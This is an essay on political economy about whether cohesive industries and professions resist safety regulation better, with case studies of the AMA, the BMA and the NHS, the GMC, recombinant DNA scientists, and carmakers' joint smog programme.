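# Industry cohesion and resistance to safety regulation, from doctors and carmakers to AI developers

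## What cohesion means and why theory points both ways

Companies and practitioners try to influence the safety rules that governments write for them. Carmakers lobby through trade associations and doctors through medical societies. When a legislature or agency proposes a rule, some groups take a single position, while in others some members support the rule and the rest oppose it. Political economists, who study how economic interests shape government decisions, have long asked whether united groups resist common safety rules better than divided ones. The question matters for doctors, carmakers, tobacco companies and chemical manufacturers, and since 2024 it has also mattered for companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI).

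### Concentration, organisation and agreement

People who write about industry power often conflate concentration, common organisation and agreement. Concentration is the share of a market held by its few largest firms. Common organisation means that members have bodies, such as a trade association, through which they act together. Agreement means that they hold the same position on a proposed rule. An industry can have any of these without the others. For example, three firms can control a market but want opposite laws, and all the small workshops in a country can dislike a rule without any of them hiring a lobbyist.

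Cohesion is the degree to which the members of an industry or profession share one position, act through common bodies and can penalise members who break away. Researchers often measure cohesion by concentration because market shares are comparatively easy to look up, but a concentrated industry may have little cohesion.

*Business Collective Action* (Buchanan, Christiansen and colleagues, 2025) reviews 99 empirical studies and ranks the ways firms organize together from formal to informal. Trade and professional associations are at the formal end, along with "peak" associations that span several industries, such as the US Chamber of Commerce. Shared board members and social clubs are at the informal end. The review also distinguishes collective action that reflects the interests of all participating firms from action that a few firms control. This distinction matters when judging cohesion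 from outside, because an association controlled by three large members can issue confident statements that most of its members would not defend. A better sign of cohesion is whether members follow the common line when doing so goes against their own interests.

An industry may defeat a rule, so that nothing binding comes into force, but it also resists successfully if it delays the rule, dilutes it, or persuades the government to accept self-regulation instead, meaning rules that the industry or profession writes and enforces on its own members. Some of this is hard to observe. Measuring dilution requires the original draft, and measuring delay requires some idea of when the rule would otherwise have arrived. Self-regulation may be as strict as a statute or hardly bind members at all. A legislator who expects to lose may also never propose the rule, which is the most complete success for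 the industry but leaves no trace for researchers to find.

### Why small groups organise more easily

The economist Mancur Olson made the best-known argument about group size in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). He disputed the assumption that people with a common interest will act on it. Defeating a rule spares every firm in the industry, including those that spent nothing to defeat it, so each firm does best when the others pay. Economists call it free riding when someone benefits from a joint effort without contributing. Olson argued that in a large group, free riding prevents voluntary action even when the members agree unanimously on the goal and how to reach it.

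Olson stated the condition for one member to act alone. Let V be the gain to the whole group, C the cost of obtaining it, and F one member's share of the gain, as a fraction. That member comes out ahead after paying the entire cost if F is greater than C/V.

Suppose a safety rule would cost an industry $1 billion in compliance, and a $40 million lobbying campaign would raise the chance of avoiding the rule by 20 percentage points. The campaign is then worth $200 million to the industry. If the industry consists of four equal firms, each stands to gain $50 million, so any one of them could pay for the whole campaign and still be $10 million ahead. If it consists of forty equal firms, each stands to gain $5 million, and none will spend $40 million to get it. The campaign's cost is a fifth of its value to the industry (C/V is 20 percent), so a firm will pay for it alone only if that firm would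 bear more than a fifth of the compliance costs.

The forty firms could split the cost at $1 million each, and each would gain an average of $4 million after paying its share. But if the chance of success rises in proportion to spending, a firm that keeps its $1 million lowers that chance by only half a percentage point, which costs it $125,000 on average. It is $875,000 better off not paying, and so is each of the other thirty-nine.

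Four firms can still have this problem. Each would rather gain $50 million while another firm pays than net $10 million by paying itself, so each may wait for another to act. Olson conceded this in a footnote, though he thought it unlikely that all of them would wait forever. Unequal size makes action easier. If one firm among forty would bear 30 percent of the compliance costs, it stands to gain $60 million from the campaign and will pay for it, while the other thirty-nine free-ride. Olson called this the "exploitation" of the great by the small.

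Olson therefore sorted groups into three types. In a "privileged" group, at least one member would provide the shared benefit alone. In an "intermediate" group, no member would, but the group is small enough for members to notice who is not contributing, and they may or may not reach a bargain. A "latent" group is so large that nobody notices who is not contributing, and it acts only with the help of selective incentives, which are benefits or penalties applied to individual members to make them contribute. The American Medical Association, for example, offered its members technical journals and help with malpractice suits. The American Association of University Professors lacked such incentives because separate learned societies ran the journals and conferences that academics needed. Olson thought this was the most likely reason professors never acquired comparable political power.

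Business lobbies fitted his scheme fairly well. Of 421 trade associations in the US metal products industry, 153 had fewer than 20 members. Business as a whole was different. In the National Association of Manufacturers, about 5 percent of members contributed about half the money.

The economist George Stigler brought group size into the theory of regulation. His main claim in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) was that industries usually acquire regulation for their own benefit, by supplying political parties with votes and money. A large industry has more votes, but it also asks for more expensive favours, provokes more opposition and has more of its own members to persuade. The smallest industries usually cannot afford to take part. Stigler also suggested, only as a plausible conjecture, that more concentrated industries can put more resources into a campaign for legislation. In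 *Free Riders and Collective Action* (1974), he preferred the term "cheap riders" and argued that firms with unequal interests often have substantial reasons to join a common effort.

Stigler wrote mostly about groups that seek regulation, such as occupations that want a licence to keep newcomers out, so his theory has to be extended to cover resistance to safety rules. He partly extended it himself, holding that the same theory explains burdensome rules and that cohesive opponents of a licensing law, such as the employers who would pay the higher wages, could "weaken, delay, or prevent" it. Critics think he overrated industry's political power in general. One essay in ProMarket, an online publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, argues that industry loses political fights far more often than he supposed.

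Esteban and Ray (2001) raise a more technical objection, about the cost of lobbying, in *Collective Action and the Group Size Paradox*. They model groups that compete for a prize, with each member choosing how much effort to give. Members of a larger group give less each, as Olson said. But if the marginal cost of effort rises, so that each further hour or dollar is harder to give than the last, many small contributions are less of a burden than a few big ones, and the larger group may contribute more in total. If a 1 percent increase in effort raises this marginal cost by at least 1 percent, the larger group has the better chance of winning, even when its members must divide the prize among themselves.

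Time fits this description because a day has only 24 hours. Money fits it less well for a group that can easily raise more, so Esteban and Ray expect rich groups to form small, narrow lobbies. Large size should then be less of a handicap for a profession whose members lobby in person than for an industry that hires lobbyists.

A firm's incentive to fight a rule also depends on whether the rule's total cost is fixed or grows with the number of firms. In the worked example, the total is $1 billion however many firms share it. If the rule instead cost each firm $250 million, a single firm out of forty would still gain $50 million after paying for the whole campaign, so it would fund the campaign alone.

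Esteban and Ray also point out that rulers have long tried to divide their opponents to beat them, which would be a strange tactic if smaller groups were always stronger.

### When a firm gains from the rule

All of this assumes that every firm wants to stop the rule. The legal scholar Posner (1974), in *Theories of Economic Regulation*, criticized theories in which an industry "captures" its regulator for ignoring conflicts among the firms. Trunk airlines and regional carriers had different interests before the same agency, and so did AT&T and Western Union. Sometimes the firms wanted regulation. American railroads supported the first Interstate Commerce Act, which banned price discrimination, because price discrimination was undermining their cartels. These were economic rules, not safety rules, but they show that a cohesive industry does not always oppose regulation.

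A firm may support a rule because it burdens competitors more than itself. Economists call this raising rivals' costs, after Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*. Their model has one dominant firm and a fringe of small ones. When the small firms' costs go up, they cut production and the market price rises. The dominant firm is better off if, at its existing output, the price rises by more than its own average cost. In symbols, it gains when

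rise in leader's average cost < rise in rivals' marginal cost ÷ [1 + e / (s × (1 − m))]

where e measures how strongly consumers cut their purchases when the price rises, s measures how strongly the small firms' output responds to price, and m is the leader's market share. Take a leader with half the market, e of 0.5 and s of 1. The bracket comes to 2, so the leader profits from any rule that raises its average cost by less than half of what the rule adds to its rivals' marginal cost. The less easily consumers can do without the product, the better the deal for the leader. Salop and Scheffman gave a mandatory product standard as an example, since it may shut rivals out while costing the dominant firm almost nothing. The rivals do not even have to go out of business for the strategy to pay.

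A safety rule can benefit a leading firm if it forces weaker competitors to close. Suppose that a rule costs each firm $20 million, that several weak firms close, and that the leader earns an extra $30 million in profit from their former customers. The leader is $10 million better off with the rule, while a surviving firm that gains no customers is $20 million worse off. The leader then has no reason to fund the industry's lobbying against the rule and some reason to fund lobbying for it. It has become a defector, a firm that leaves the common position and accepts or supports regulation. To keep it from defecting, the other firms would need to offer a benefit or threaten a penalty worth more than $10 million, which a trade association could not do if its only penalty were exclusion from its annual conference.

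This complicates the case for concentration. A large market share makes a firm willing to pay for lobbying by itself, but it may also make that firm the one most likely to gain when small competitors close.

Whether the leader gains from a rule depends largely on the kind of costs it imposes. The economists Macedoni and Weinberger distinguish fixed costs, which a firm pays once however much it sells, from costs that rise with each unit sold. Their example of a fixed cost is a $500,000 legal bill for compliance paperwork, which could bankrupt a company with $2 million in revenue but would barely affect one with $200 billion. The same bill adds $5 per item for a firm that sells 100,000 items and 5 cents per item for a firm that sells 10 million. Every firm's profits fall at first, but then the least profitable firms close and the survivors take over their customers. For a large and profitable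 survivor, the new customers can be worth more than the bill. Testing, reporting and monitoring requirements tend to work like this, and Philip Morris's support for the 2009 US tobacco law is a well-known example. A tax of a dollar per item gives the large firm no such advantage, and Macedoni and Weinberger expect firms of every size to oppose it.

That expectation holds only if the cost per unit is the same for everyone. Salop and Scheffman cite an industry-wide wage contract that, on one economist's analysis, raised costs more for small, labour-intensive firms than for large, mechanised ones. Hviid and Olczak note in *Raising rivals fixed costs* that the traditional theory was about variable costs of this kind. Large firms may also oppose a rule that imposes fixed costs. A chemical company with billions invested in specialised plant may face a far larger refitting bill than a smaller competitor,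 and Macedoni and Weinberger find that such capital-heavy firms tend to oppose regulation.

### Why unity may be a weakness

Unity may hurt an industry even when no company defects. The arguments for this are looser than those about free riding and rivals' costs, and they rest more on plausibility than on a worked-out model.

Cohesion can also speed up regulation by making bargaining easier, if an industry association's leaders decide to accept the rule. Posner observed that the cost of negotiating rises quickly with the number of parties. He was explaining why legislatures are slow, but the same reasoning applies to regulators. A regulator facing forty firms with no common representative has to deal with each one separately, because a settlement with one does not bind the others. An association that can commit its members needs only one settlement, and it can punish members who break the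 deal with whatever power it has to punish those who defect from a campaign against the rule. That power also makes self-regulation a more credible substitute for law. Olson noted that American states often let professional bodies govern and discipline their own members, which would make little sense if members could ignore those bodies.

The other argument is about salience, the degree to which the public notices and cares about an issue. When a whole industry opposes a safety rule, journalists have an easy story and politicians have a convenient opponent. Olson comes close to this argument but does not make it. In his account, a single industry wins tariffs and tax loopholes because it is usually the only organised group that cares about them. On a question that divides the whole country, it faces organised labour and other large groups, and is much less powerful. If that is right, unity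 helps an industry most on obscure questions, and the industry can lose that benefit by drawing attention to itself.

### What the theories predict

The histories of particular industries can count for or against these arguments, because the arguments lead to different expectations.

- Groups with a few large members, or with benefits and penalties that members take seriously, should defeat, delay or dilute more rules than groups that have neither. When such a group splits, its results should get worse.
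- Agreement without organisation should achieve little, however unanimous it is.
- Rules with high fixed costs should divide an industry by size, with the largest firms most likely to defect unless they have expensive plant to refit. Rules that add the same cost to every unit should keep it together.
- Unity should help less as public attention grows. A cohesive industry that loses a prominent fight after years of winning quiet ones would fit this expectation.
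- Cohesive groups should obtain self-regulation more often than divided ones. If their leaders decide to accept a law, it should pass quickly.

The order of events matters in testing any of these. Firms may defect because they can already see that a rule will pass and want to influence its wording. The split would then result from the industry's defeat, although in a summary written afterwards it would look like the cause.

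## Doctors and molecular biologists against outside control

Mancur Olson attributed the political strength of the American Medical Association (AMA) partly to the selective incentives it offered its members. The AMA's local societies also had penalties that could ruin a doctor's career. The fullest early account of these penalties is *The American Medical Association*, a 1954 Yale Law Journal study that drew on court records and on questionnaires from 24 state medical societies.

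### How local societies kept doctors in line

American doctors joined the AMA through one of its 1,987 county societies, each of which chose its own members. A rejected applicant had no right to a hearing and nobody to appeal to. Half of the state societies reported that more than 90 percent of the eligible, practising doctors in their states belonged.

Membership mattered most for access to hospitals. In 1934 the AMA's House of Delegates, its governing assembly, advised every hospital accredited to train interns to appoint only society members to its staff. One Milwaukee hospital kept on several doctors after their society had expelled them for joining a group practice whose patients paid a fixed sum in advance. The Wisconsin society told the hospital it was recommending that the hospital be removed from the list of approved intern hospitals. A week later the superintendent wrote that the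 doctors had lost their privileges. By the early 1950s, five state societies reported that practically all the hospital beds in their states were in hospitals that required membership.

An expelled doctor also lost referrals, because colleagues who worked with him risked their own good standing. One society circulated a "white list" of approved doctors. Malpractice insurers sometimes charged non-members 20 to 100 percent more, or refused to cover them. Michael Shadid had belonged to his county society in Oklahoma for over a decade when he founded a cooperative hospital that undercut other doctors' prices. The society dissolved itself and re-formed without him, according to an account from San José State University.

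Societies rarely had to go this far. Eleven of them had expelled nobody in the previous five years, probably both because doctors agreed with the AMA and because they were afraid of it. Channing Frothingham, a Boston physician who supported national health insurance, told Congress that colleagues approved of it but kept quiet for fear of retaliation, according to the Otago Daily Times' *American Doctors Oppose National Health Scheme* (1949). Yet few doctors joined dissenting groups, even though they could do so without leaving the AMA. One such group had only about 700 members. The best-documented punishments also fell on doctors who joined rival payment schemes, not on those who only disagreed with the AMA.

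### The levy against Truman's plan

President Truman wanted a tax-financed insurance scheme that would cover everyone and pay private doctors and hospitals. After he unexpectedly won the November 1948 election, the AMA's delegates voted to ask each member for $25 to raise $3.5 million. The levy was voluntary, so any of the roughly 140,000 members could free-ride.

A group of 148 doctors signed a letter of protest, and the county societies of Manhattan and Brooklyn voted against the levy, though Manhattan's later reversed its vote. In Massachusetts only 49 percent of members had paid by September 1949. But by December about 80 percent of members nationally had paid, far more than Olson's theory would predict for a group of that size with no penalty for not paying. That month the AMA voted for permanent dues of $25 a year, the first in its history, and from 1950 doctors had to pay them to belong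 to the national association.

The money went to Whitaker & Baxter, a California public relations firm that had already helped defeat a state insurance plan. The firm spent $1,394,000 in eight months, according to Time's *Expensive Operation*. Doctors gave their patients nearly 20 million pamphlets in the first year, and congressmen heard from their own physicians. In October 1950, just before the midterm elections, the AMA advertised in 10,033 newspapers. Banks, druggists and other businesses bought supporting advertisements. The Yale study cites a contemporary figure of $2 million for these, while *Why Doesn't the United States Have National Health Insurance?* (Alsan and Neberai, 2024) cites one of $19 million.

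Truman's plan never passed. To estimate how much the campaign contributed, Alsan and Neberai compared places that received many advertisements and pamphlets with places that received few, before and after it began. An increase of one standard deviation in exposure, roughly the gap between an average place and a heavily targeted one, accounted for about a fifth of the growth in private health insurance between 1949 and 1954. It also lowered public support for national insurance by about six percentage points. These estimates are reliable only if nothing else changed at the same time in the heavily targeted places. Alsan and Neberai controlled for incomes and union membership, the things most likely to have changed.

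These results show that the campaign changed opinions, but not that Congress would have passed the plan without it. The Social Security Administration's *The Evolution of Medicare* recounts that an earlier national insurance bill, which President Roosevelt did not officially support, died in committee during the war, years before the levy.

### Why the same association lost on Medicare

In 1965 Congress created Medicare, federal health insurance for people aged 65 and over, despite opposition from the American Medical Association (AMA). The association had not become noticeably less cohesive. About 65 percent of American doctors belonged in the early 1950s, and in 1961 it had 177,337 of the country's 253,233 doctors, or 70 percent, according to Time's *The A.M.A. & the U.S.A*. It still spent $1 million fighting the bill in the first three months of 1965, according to a Columbia University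 lecture.

Public opinion does not explain the difference well either. Polls in the 1940s found majorities for national insurance, as high as 74 percent in one by Fortune magazine, and about two-thirds of voters favoured Medicare in 1964. Both fights were also prominent, so public attention alone does not explain the AMA's defeat.

The AMA's opponents had changed more than the AMA had. In 1957 the AFL-CIO, a federation of trade unions with 14 million members, made health insurance for the elderly its top legislative priority, and its staff redrafted the bill. The doctors also began to lose allies. The Social Security Administration's *The Fourth Round* describes how the American Hospital Association conceded in 1958 that the elderly had a problem that might require action, because hospitals were struggling with patients who could not pay. The nurses' association supported the bill. Private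 insurers found old people unprofitable, and a few smaller companies endorsed Medicare, although the industry never formally dropped its opposition.

The proposal was also harder to attack. It covered only the elderly, whose hospital bills were rising much faster than their incomes. By 1964 only about one in four had adequate private hospital insurance. In 1960 the AMA had helped write a weaker alternative, the Kerr-Mills program of state aid for elderly people who could not pay their medical bills. After more than three years only 32 states were running it, and five of them received 83 percent of the federal money.

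The 1964 election settled the fight over Medicare. Democrats won 295 of the 435 House seats, and Wilbur Mills, the committee chairman who had blocked the bill for years, began to support it. The AMA then promoted a substitute called Eldercare, which it advertised as more comprehensive than Medicare. This encouraged Mills's committee to broaden Medicare.

The AMA's resistance partly succeeded by the definition used for the other industries here. Medicare became law eight years after the first serious bill, left doctors in private practice and forbade federal officials to supervise how they practised. But the profession's unity was not enough to prevent the law, given organised opponents, wavering allies and an electoral landslide.

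### Britain's doctors and the boycott that collapsed

British doctors voted against the National Health Service (NHS) by larger margins than American doctors ever recorded against Truman's plan, but the service still opened on schedule. The 1946 law gave the government ownership of most hospitals and offered every family doctor a public contract. The British Medical Association (BMA), the doctors' main professional body, opposed the terms. Its members were divided at first, voting 23,110 to 18,972 against the scheme in 1946. Time reported that the Royal College of Physicians, most military doctors and most low-paid doctors sided with Aneurin Bevan, the health minister.

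By early 1948 the opposition looked almost unanimous. *BMA Opposes Health Act* reported that a meeting of 370 doctors in January resolved without dissent that all practitioners should reject the Act in its existing form. In the February ballot, doctors voted 40,814 to 4,735 against it, and 82 percent of those on the register took part, according to The Spectator's *After the Plebiscite* (1948). Hansard (1948), the record of Parliament, shows that Bevan had objected before the vote that each doctor had to sign the ballot paper and return it to an association campaigning for one answer. Signed ballots may have inflated the majority, but hardly by enough to reverse it.

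Bevan is said to have broken this united opposition by paying off the consultants, the senior hospital specialists. Greener (2006), in *Where are the medical voices raised in protest?*, repeats Bevan's remark that he had stuffed their mouths with gold, and credits the deal with splitting the profession. Consultants could keep private patients while drawing an NHS salary, and some received extra payments called merit awards. A third of consultants had merit awards by the late 1950s, according to Nuffield Trust's *1958–1967*.

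The dates do not fit this story very well. In late January 1948, although the Act already contained the main outline of their position, consultants at a BMA meeting rejected Bevan's proposals by 766 votes to 11, according to Hansard (1948). A peer who had worked with Bevan recalled in Hansard (1960) that most consultants were completely indifferent to the merit awards when Bevan introduced them. The separate terms probably mattered more because they kept the consultants' leaders in contact with Bevan. In March the Royal College of Physicians, under its president Lord Moran, asked him to legislate against a full-time salaried service.

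Family doctors feared that kind of service because it would have turned them from independent practitioners into state employees. *New Plebiscite* reported at the time that Bevan promised in April not to impose a basic salary on them or create a full-time salaried service by regulation. The number of doctors willing to serve rose from 4,084 in February to 12,799 in May, but a narrow majority of 13,891 still refused.

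The Spectator (1948) noted that the BMA had said it would advise a boycott only if at least 13,000 family doctors voted to refuse, but 9,588 did. The threshold made sense because if nearly everyone refused, the service could not open and no doctor would lose much by refusing. The vote showed that many would join, so a doctor who refused would lose patients and income to colleagues offering free treatment nearby. The BMA agreed to cooperate on 28 May.

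Corrigan reports in *Just what was the BMA opposing in 1948?* that more than 90 percent of family doctors joined the NHS in July 1948, and concludes that the BMA's resistance is feeble when politicians challenge it. That conclusion leaves out Bevan's concessions, which the British Medical Journal wrote at the time had changed many doctors' minds (reprinted in *Fifty years ago*, 1998). Although its boycott failed, the BMA won its main demand. It also had far less control over hospital posts than the American medical societies did, because the government was about to take over the hospitals.

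These American and British campaigns were all about payment and control. Doctors were resisting a new paymaster, not rules to protect patients from dangerous treatment, so the campaigns are only indirect evidence about safety regulation.

### The General Medical Council after Bristol and Shipman

Britain had long left doctors largely to regulate themselves on safety. Parliament created the General Medical Council (GMC) in 1858 to keep the register of qualified doctors, and the council could strike off those guilty of serious misconduct. By the 1990s it had about a hundred members, just over half of them doctors elected by other doctors.

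Two scandals discredited this arrangement. The first was at the Bristol Royal Infirmary, where a public inquiry under Ian Kennedy estimated in 2001 that 30 to 35 more children under the age of one had died after heart surgery between 1991 and 1995 than would have died at a typical unit. An anaesthetist, Stephen Bolsin, had raised concerns about the death rates with colleagues for years and eventually left for Australia. The second scandal concerned Harold Shipman, a family doctor near Manchester who was convicted in 2000 of murdering 15 patients. A later inquiry under the judge Janet Smith identified 215 victims. The GMC had let Shipman off with a warning in 1976, after a court convicted him of forging prescriptions to feed a drug habit.

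In 2004 Smith concluded that the GMC had been too ready to put doctors' interests before patients', and she objected to a council dominated by members elected by doctors. She treated doctors' solidarity as evidence against self-regulation. The government abolished the elections, and since 2009 all members have been appointed, half of them doctors and half lay people. Disciplinary panels also moved from the criminal standard of proof to the lower civil one.

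The scale of the deaths could explain this outcome however cohesive the profession was, since it is hard to imagine any government leaving the council alone after Shipman. Doctors still kept half the seats, and regular checks on their fitness to practise did not begin until the end of 2012, although the GMC had accepted them in principle around the time of the scandals.

### Biologists write their own rules

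Molecular biologists considered the safety of their work before anyone had been hurt. In the early 1970s they learned to join DNA from different organisms and grow it in bacteria, a technique called recombinant DNA. The usual host was *E. coli*, which also lives in the human gut. Some microbiologists worried that a modified strain might escape and spread disease. In July 1974 eleven scientists led by Paul Berg of Stanford asked their colleagues worldwide to postpone the riskiest experiments. AI researchers have since cited this precedent in their own open letters.

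Researchers generally observed the moratorium. In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California to decide what should replace it. They voted to keep the ban on the most worrying experiments and to ask the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded most American biomedical research, for graded safety standards. They also wanted "biological containment", the use of *E. coli* strains too weak to survive outside the laboratory. According to Time's *Doomsday*, the scientists thought they had calmed the public, but newspapers responded with alarming headlines.

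Senator Edward Kennedy complained that the participants had made public policy in private, according to *Germ line gene editing*. The NIH guidelines of June 1976 set four levels of laboratory containment and prohibited some experiments. They did not resolve Kennedy's complaint, because they applied only to NIH-funded researchers and companies could ignore them.

Several bills in 1977 would have closed the gap. Kennedy's would have set up a federal commission to license and inspect laboratories, with fines of up to $10,000 a day for each violation, according to Reason's *The Scientists' Faustian Bargain*. Representative Paul Rogers proposed a milder law that left enforcement to the health department. Nearly everyone agreed that the NIH guidelines would supply the safety standards, but there was disagreement over who would enforce them and whether towns and states could be stricter.

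Many scientists wanted a federal law, provided that it had a strong preemption clause to override local rules. Harvard lobbied for such a clause. When an amendment weakened it in Rogers's bill, the university withdrew its support, and the chairman of the House commerce committee asked a Harvard lobbyist to draft another version, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Red Tape and DNA*. The American Society for Microbiology led a wider campaign against Kennedy's commission. At a June 1977 research conference, 137 scientists signed a letter warning Congress that legislation could stifle their work.

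Kennedy withdrew his support from his own bill that autumn. Rogers's bill did not reach a full House vote, and a revised version failed in 1978. Members of Congress introduced about sixteen bills on recombinant DNA within a few years and passed none.

### The dissenters and the city of Cambridge

The biologists were less united than this result suggests. Ethan Signer of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and Liebe Cavalieri of the Sloan-Kettering Institute took their doubts to Congress, and the Nobel laureate George Wald opposed the work at his own university, Harvard. Critics argued that the people who wanted to do the experiments should not judge their safety, least of all through the agency that funded the work. *Dealing With Experts*, by Science for the People, a left-wing organisation of scientists, welcomed the fact that the research was no longer a matter for "self regulation".

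The Harvard Crimson's *Gene Envy* (1977), an article hostile to the researchers, claims that junior faculty endangered their careers by objecting to the work of tenured colleagues. It quotes Ursula Goodenough, an associate professor of biology who dropped out of the debate: "I didn't want to lay my head on this particular block". She said that everyone involved had felt pressure. Pressure may also explain why some Harvard professors who believed that the public had a right to check the research stayed silent while administrators lobbied to override local rules.

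The split had its clearest effect in Cambridge, Massachusetts, the home of Harvard and MIT. In 1976 Harvard planned a laboratory for experiments at P3, the second-highest level of containment. Mayor Alfred Vellucci, a longstanding opponent of the university, warned that something like Frankenstein's monster might crawl out of the laboratory. The universities agreed to suspend P3 work while a board of eight citizens heard from scientists on both sides. In February 1977 the city council allowed the research under an ordinance only slightly stricter than the NIH guidelines, as Time reported.

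The city where eminent scientists disagreed in public passed a binding law, while Congress, which heard a much more united message from the scientific societies, passed none. This is weak evidence that cohesion helps a profession resist regulation. A city council can act faster than Congress, and a mayor with a grievance against Harvard might have intervened without Wald's help. The ordinance was also mild enough for most researchers to accept with relief.

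### New evidence or lobbying?

The bills may have failed because the danger turned out to be small, and the timing supports this explanation. In June 1977 specialists in infectious disease met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, and their chairman, Sherwood Gorbach, reported that inserting foreign DNA could not turn the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* into an epidemic germ. That summer Stanley Cohen of Stanford circulated results suggesting that bacteria could recombine foreign DNA under natural conditions, which would make the experiments less novel than critics feared. Kennedy withdrew his support within weeks, citing new scientific information.

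But scientists who opposed the bills chose what evidence to send to Congress and presented it as more conclusive than it was. Some participants at Falmouth objected that Gorbach's summary left out risks that the meeting had not resolved, such as the transfer of DNA from the laboratory strain to hardier bacteria. Results from the most direct test, in which researchers put the DNA of a tumour virus into bacteria and exposed mice to them, were not published until 1979.

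Low risk alone would not have defeated the milder bills either, since their main purpose was to apply existing guidelines to companies. Those bills also suffered from disputes over preemption and from administrative details that invited objections. The most likely explanation is that the new evidence gave Kennedy a respectable reason to back down, and that organised scientists made sure he heard it in its strongest form. Without the evidence, the lobbying would have looked like self-interest. The lobbyists were also mostly right about the risk, which shows that the failure of a safety bill does not always leave the public less protected. Later tests were reassuring, and the NIH relaxed its guidelines in stages from the end of 1978.

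### Control of entry and commercial rivalry

Doctors could punish a colleague because they controlled what he needed to practise medicine. In the United States, the AMA set standards for medical schools, and state medical societies dominated the boards that issued licences. An established doctor who broke with his colleagues still needed hospital beds and referrals. British doctors controlled the register through the GMC, but the BMA could not have its members struck off for joining the NHS.

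Biologists had no licence to lose, but they needed posts, grants and publications, and senior scientists decided who got them. This gave the leaders of the field influence over junior scientists but very little over someone like Wald, who already had tenure and a Nobel Prize. The moratorium also depended on the field being small. Few laboratories could do the experiments in 1974, and most of those knew what the others were working on.

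Those laboratories did compete to publish first, and a group that ignored the moratorium could have gained several months on the others. But it would have struggled to claim credit for results it was not supposed to have. Companies face a different temptation because they can profit from work they keep secret. Almost no recombinant DNA industry existed in 1974, so Berg could ask for a pause without asking anyone to give up customers. That was changing while Congress debated. Genentech, the first company founded to exploit the technique, opened in 1976, and Stanford and the University of California had applied for patents. Because the bills failed, such companies remained free to decide whether to follow the NIH guidelines.

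## American carmakers, united in the 1950s and divided in 2019

Like the biologists who paused their experiments in 1974, American carmakers in the 1950s could put off reducing smog without losing customers, because buyers would not pay extra for cleaner exhaust. For about fifteen years they handled the problem through a joint programme, which the US Justice Department called a conspiracy in a 1969 lawsuit. In 2019, carmakers split publicly over California's emission rules, and the department investigated those that had accepted stricter limits.

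### The joint committee and the patent agreement

In 1951 Arie Haagen-Smit, a chemist at the California Institute of Technology, showed that sunlight turns petrol vapour and nitrogen oxides into the irritating haze that hung over Los Angeles. The carmakers had denied that cars contributed to it. Once scientists accepted his theory, the companies admitted that cars contributed and passed the problem to their trade association, the Automobile Manufacturers Association, whose members built about 99 percent of American cars, trucks and buses.

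In December 1953 the association formed a committee of engineers from its member companies. It reported to the companies' engineering vice-presidents, who reported to a board of the companies' presidents and chairmen. Few industry associations have had so much authority over their members.

The fullest account of what followed is a confidential Justice Department memorandum that Representative Burton of California printed in the Congressional Record (1971). In it, prosecutors recommended criminal charges against the association and the four largest companies: General Motors (GM), Ford, Chrysler and American Motors. The memorandum quotes company documents and sworn grand jury testimony at length, but prosecutors chose the quotations, which were never tested at trial.

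The companies signed a patent-sharing agreement in July 1955, and it had three main parts:

- Each company let the others use its pollution-control patents without charge. If it had bought a patent for more than $300, the others had to pay a share of the price.
- If a company licensed an outside inventor's patent, the others could use the patent at the same royalty rate.
- A company that received an idea from an outsider had to send it to the joint committee, after the outsider had signed a waiver. The companies dropped this requirement from the text in 1957 on legal advice, but an American Motors engineer testified that they still followed it.

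Sharing patents can speed up research by sparing each company from repeating the others' work. Among the carmakers, it also meant that a company gained nothing by getting ahead and lost nothing by being slow, because it could use whatever the others invented. An outside inventor effectively faced a single buyer. The manager of the association's patent department agreed under questioning that the first royalty an inventor accepted became a ceiling for all the rest, though the manager thought the extra sales would make up for it.

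### Agreed dates for pollution controls

The prosecutors said the companies also had understandings, not contained in the patent agreement, that they would not compete for publicity over a solution to smog, would announce any device together, and would all install it on the same date. Minutes from January 1958 show the engineering vice-presidents endorsing a single announcement and a "uniform adoption date". The association's patent manager said he believed no company had ever fitted a device on its own. He also pointed out that a common date could hurry a company that was not ready as well as hold back one that was.

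The first test was a valve that sent fumes from the crankcase, the housing around the crankshaft, back to the engine to be burned. Experts attributed about a quarter of a car's pollution to those fumes. GM found in 1959 that a valve already in use on military vehicles would work. The companies extended their patent agreement to cover it and fitted it to 1961 models, but only in California. According to an American Motors memorandum, one reason to announce the move early was that the news might slow down the state's regulators.

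American Motors and Studebaker-Packard were willing to fit the valve nationwide on 1962 models, and engineers at GM and Ford wrote that their companies could do the same, but none did. Abraham Ribicoff, the federal health secretary, then threatened to ask Congress for a law unless the valve was on all 1964 models. Time's *Autos Blow by Blow* reported that the companies put it on their 1963 models, a year before his deadline. On this evidence, the agreement delayed the valve outside California by about one model year, and the threat of a law ended the delay.

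The valve added a similar amount to every car, about $10 by the association's estimate, and a shared cost like that should keep an industry together. Customers did not want the valve, so the companies did not need a conspiracy to avoid fitting it, and any of them might have waited for a law anyway. The agreement mainly protected them against one company showing regulators that it could be done.

### Chrysler wavers and outside suppliers end the delay

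Chrysler came close to being that company. Its engineers reduced exhaust pollution with a valve and adjustments to the carburettor, distributor and spark timing, while GM, Ford and American Motors were working on systems that needed an air pump. Chrysler therefore had a simpler solution than its rivals and more to gain from using it first. In October 1961 a Du Pont chemist asked Charles Heinen, who ran Chrysler's programme, why the company did not seek California's approval. Heinen replied that Chrysler would be "severely chastised by the rest of the industry". He called Chrysler a relatively small cog and implied that GM and Ford were making the decisions.

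An American Motors letter of 1962 reported a theory that GM, which spent far more on smog research than anyone else, was threatening to overshadow Chrysler with its own publicity unless Chrysler slowed down. That was hearsay among competitors, but Chrysler did hesitate. It applied for California's approval only in late 1963. Los Angeles County rewarded the company by buying about 1,000 of its cars in 1964.

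The other companies treated this as a breach. By February Chrysler was telling Ford that it wanted to cooperate again, and Ford's president, Arjay Miller, wrote on the report that Chrysler was "playing us as suckers". Chrysler then joined the others in announcing they would meet California's exhaust standard on 1967 models. That June, however, Chrysler told an outside supplier that it could have equipped its 1965 models if required.

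A California law decided the matter. It required every carmaker to start fitting exhaust controls to new cars within a year of the state approving two exhaust devices, whoever made them. On 17 June 1964 the state's Motor Vehicle Pollution Control Board approved four, all from companies outside the car industry. Carmakers without their own devices would now have to buy them from these companies. In August the carmakers announced that they would fit their own systems to 1966 models, a year earlier than they had said in March was possible.

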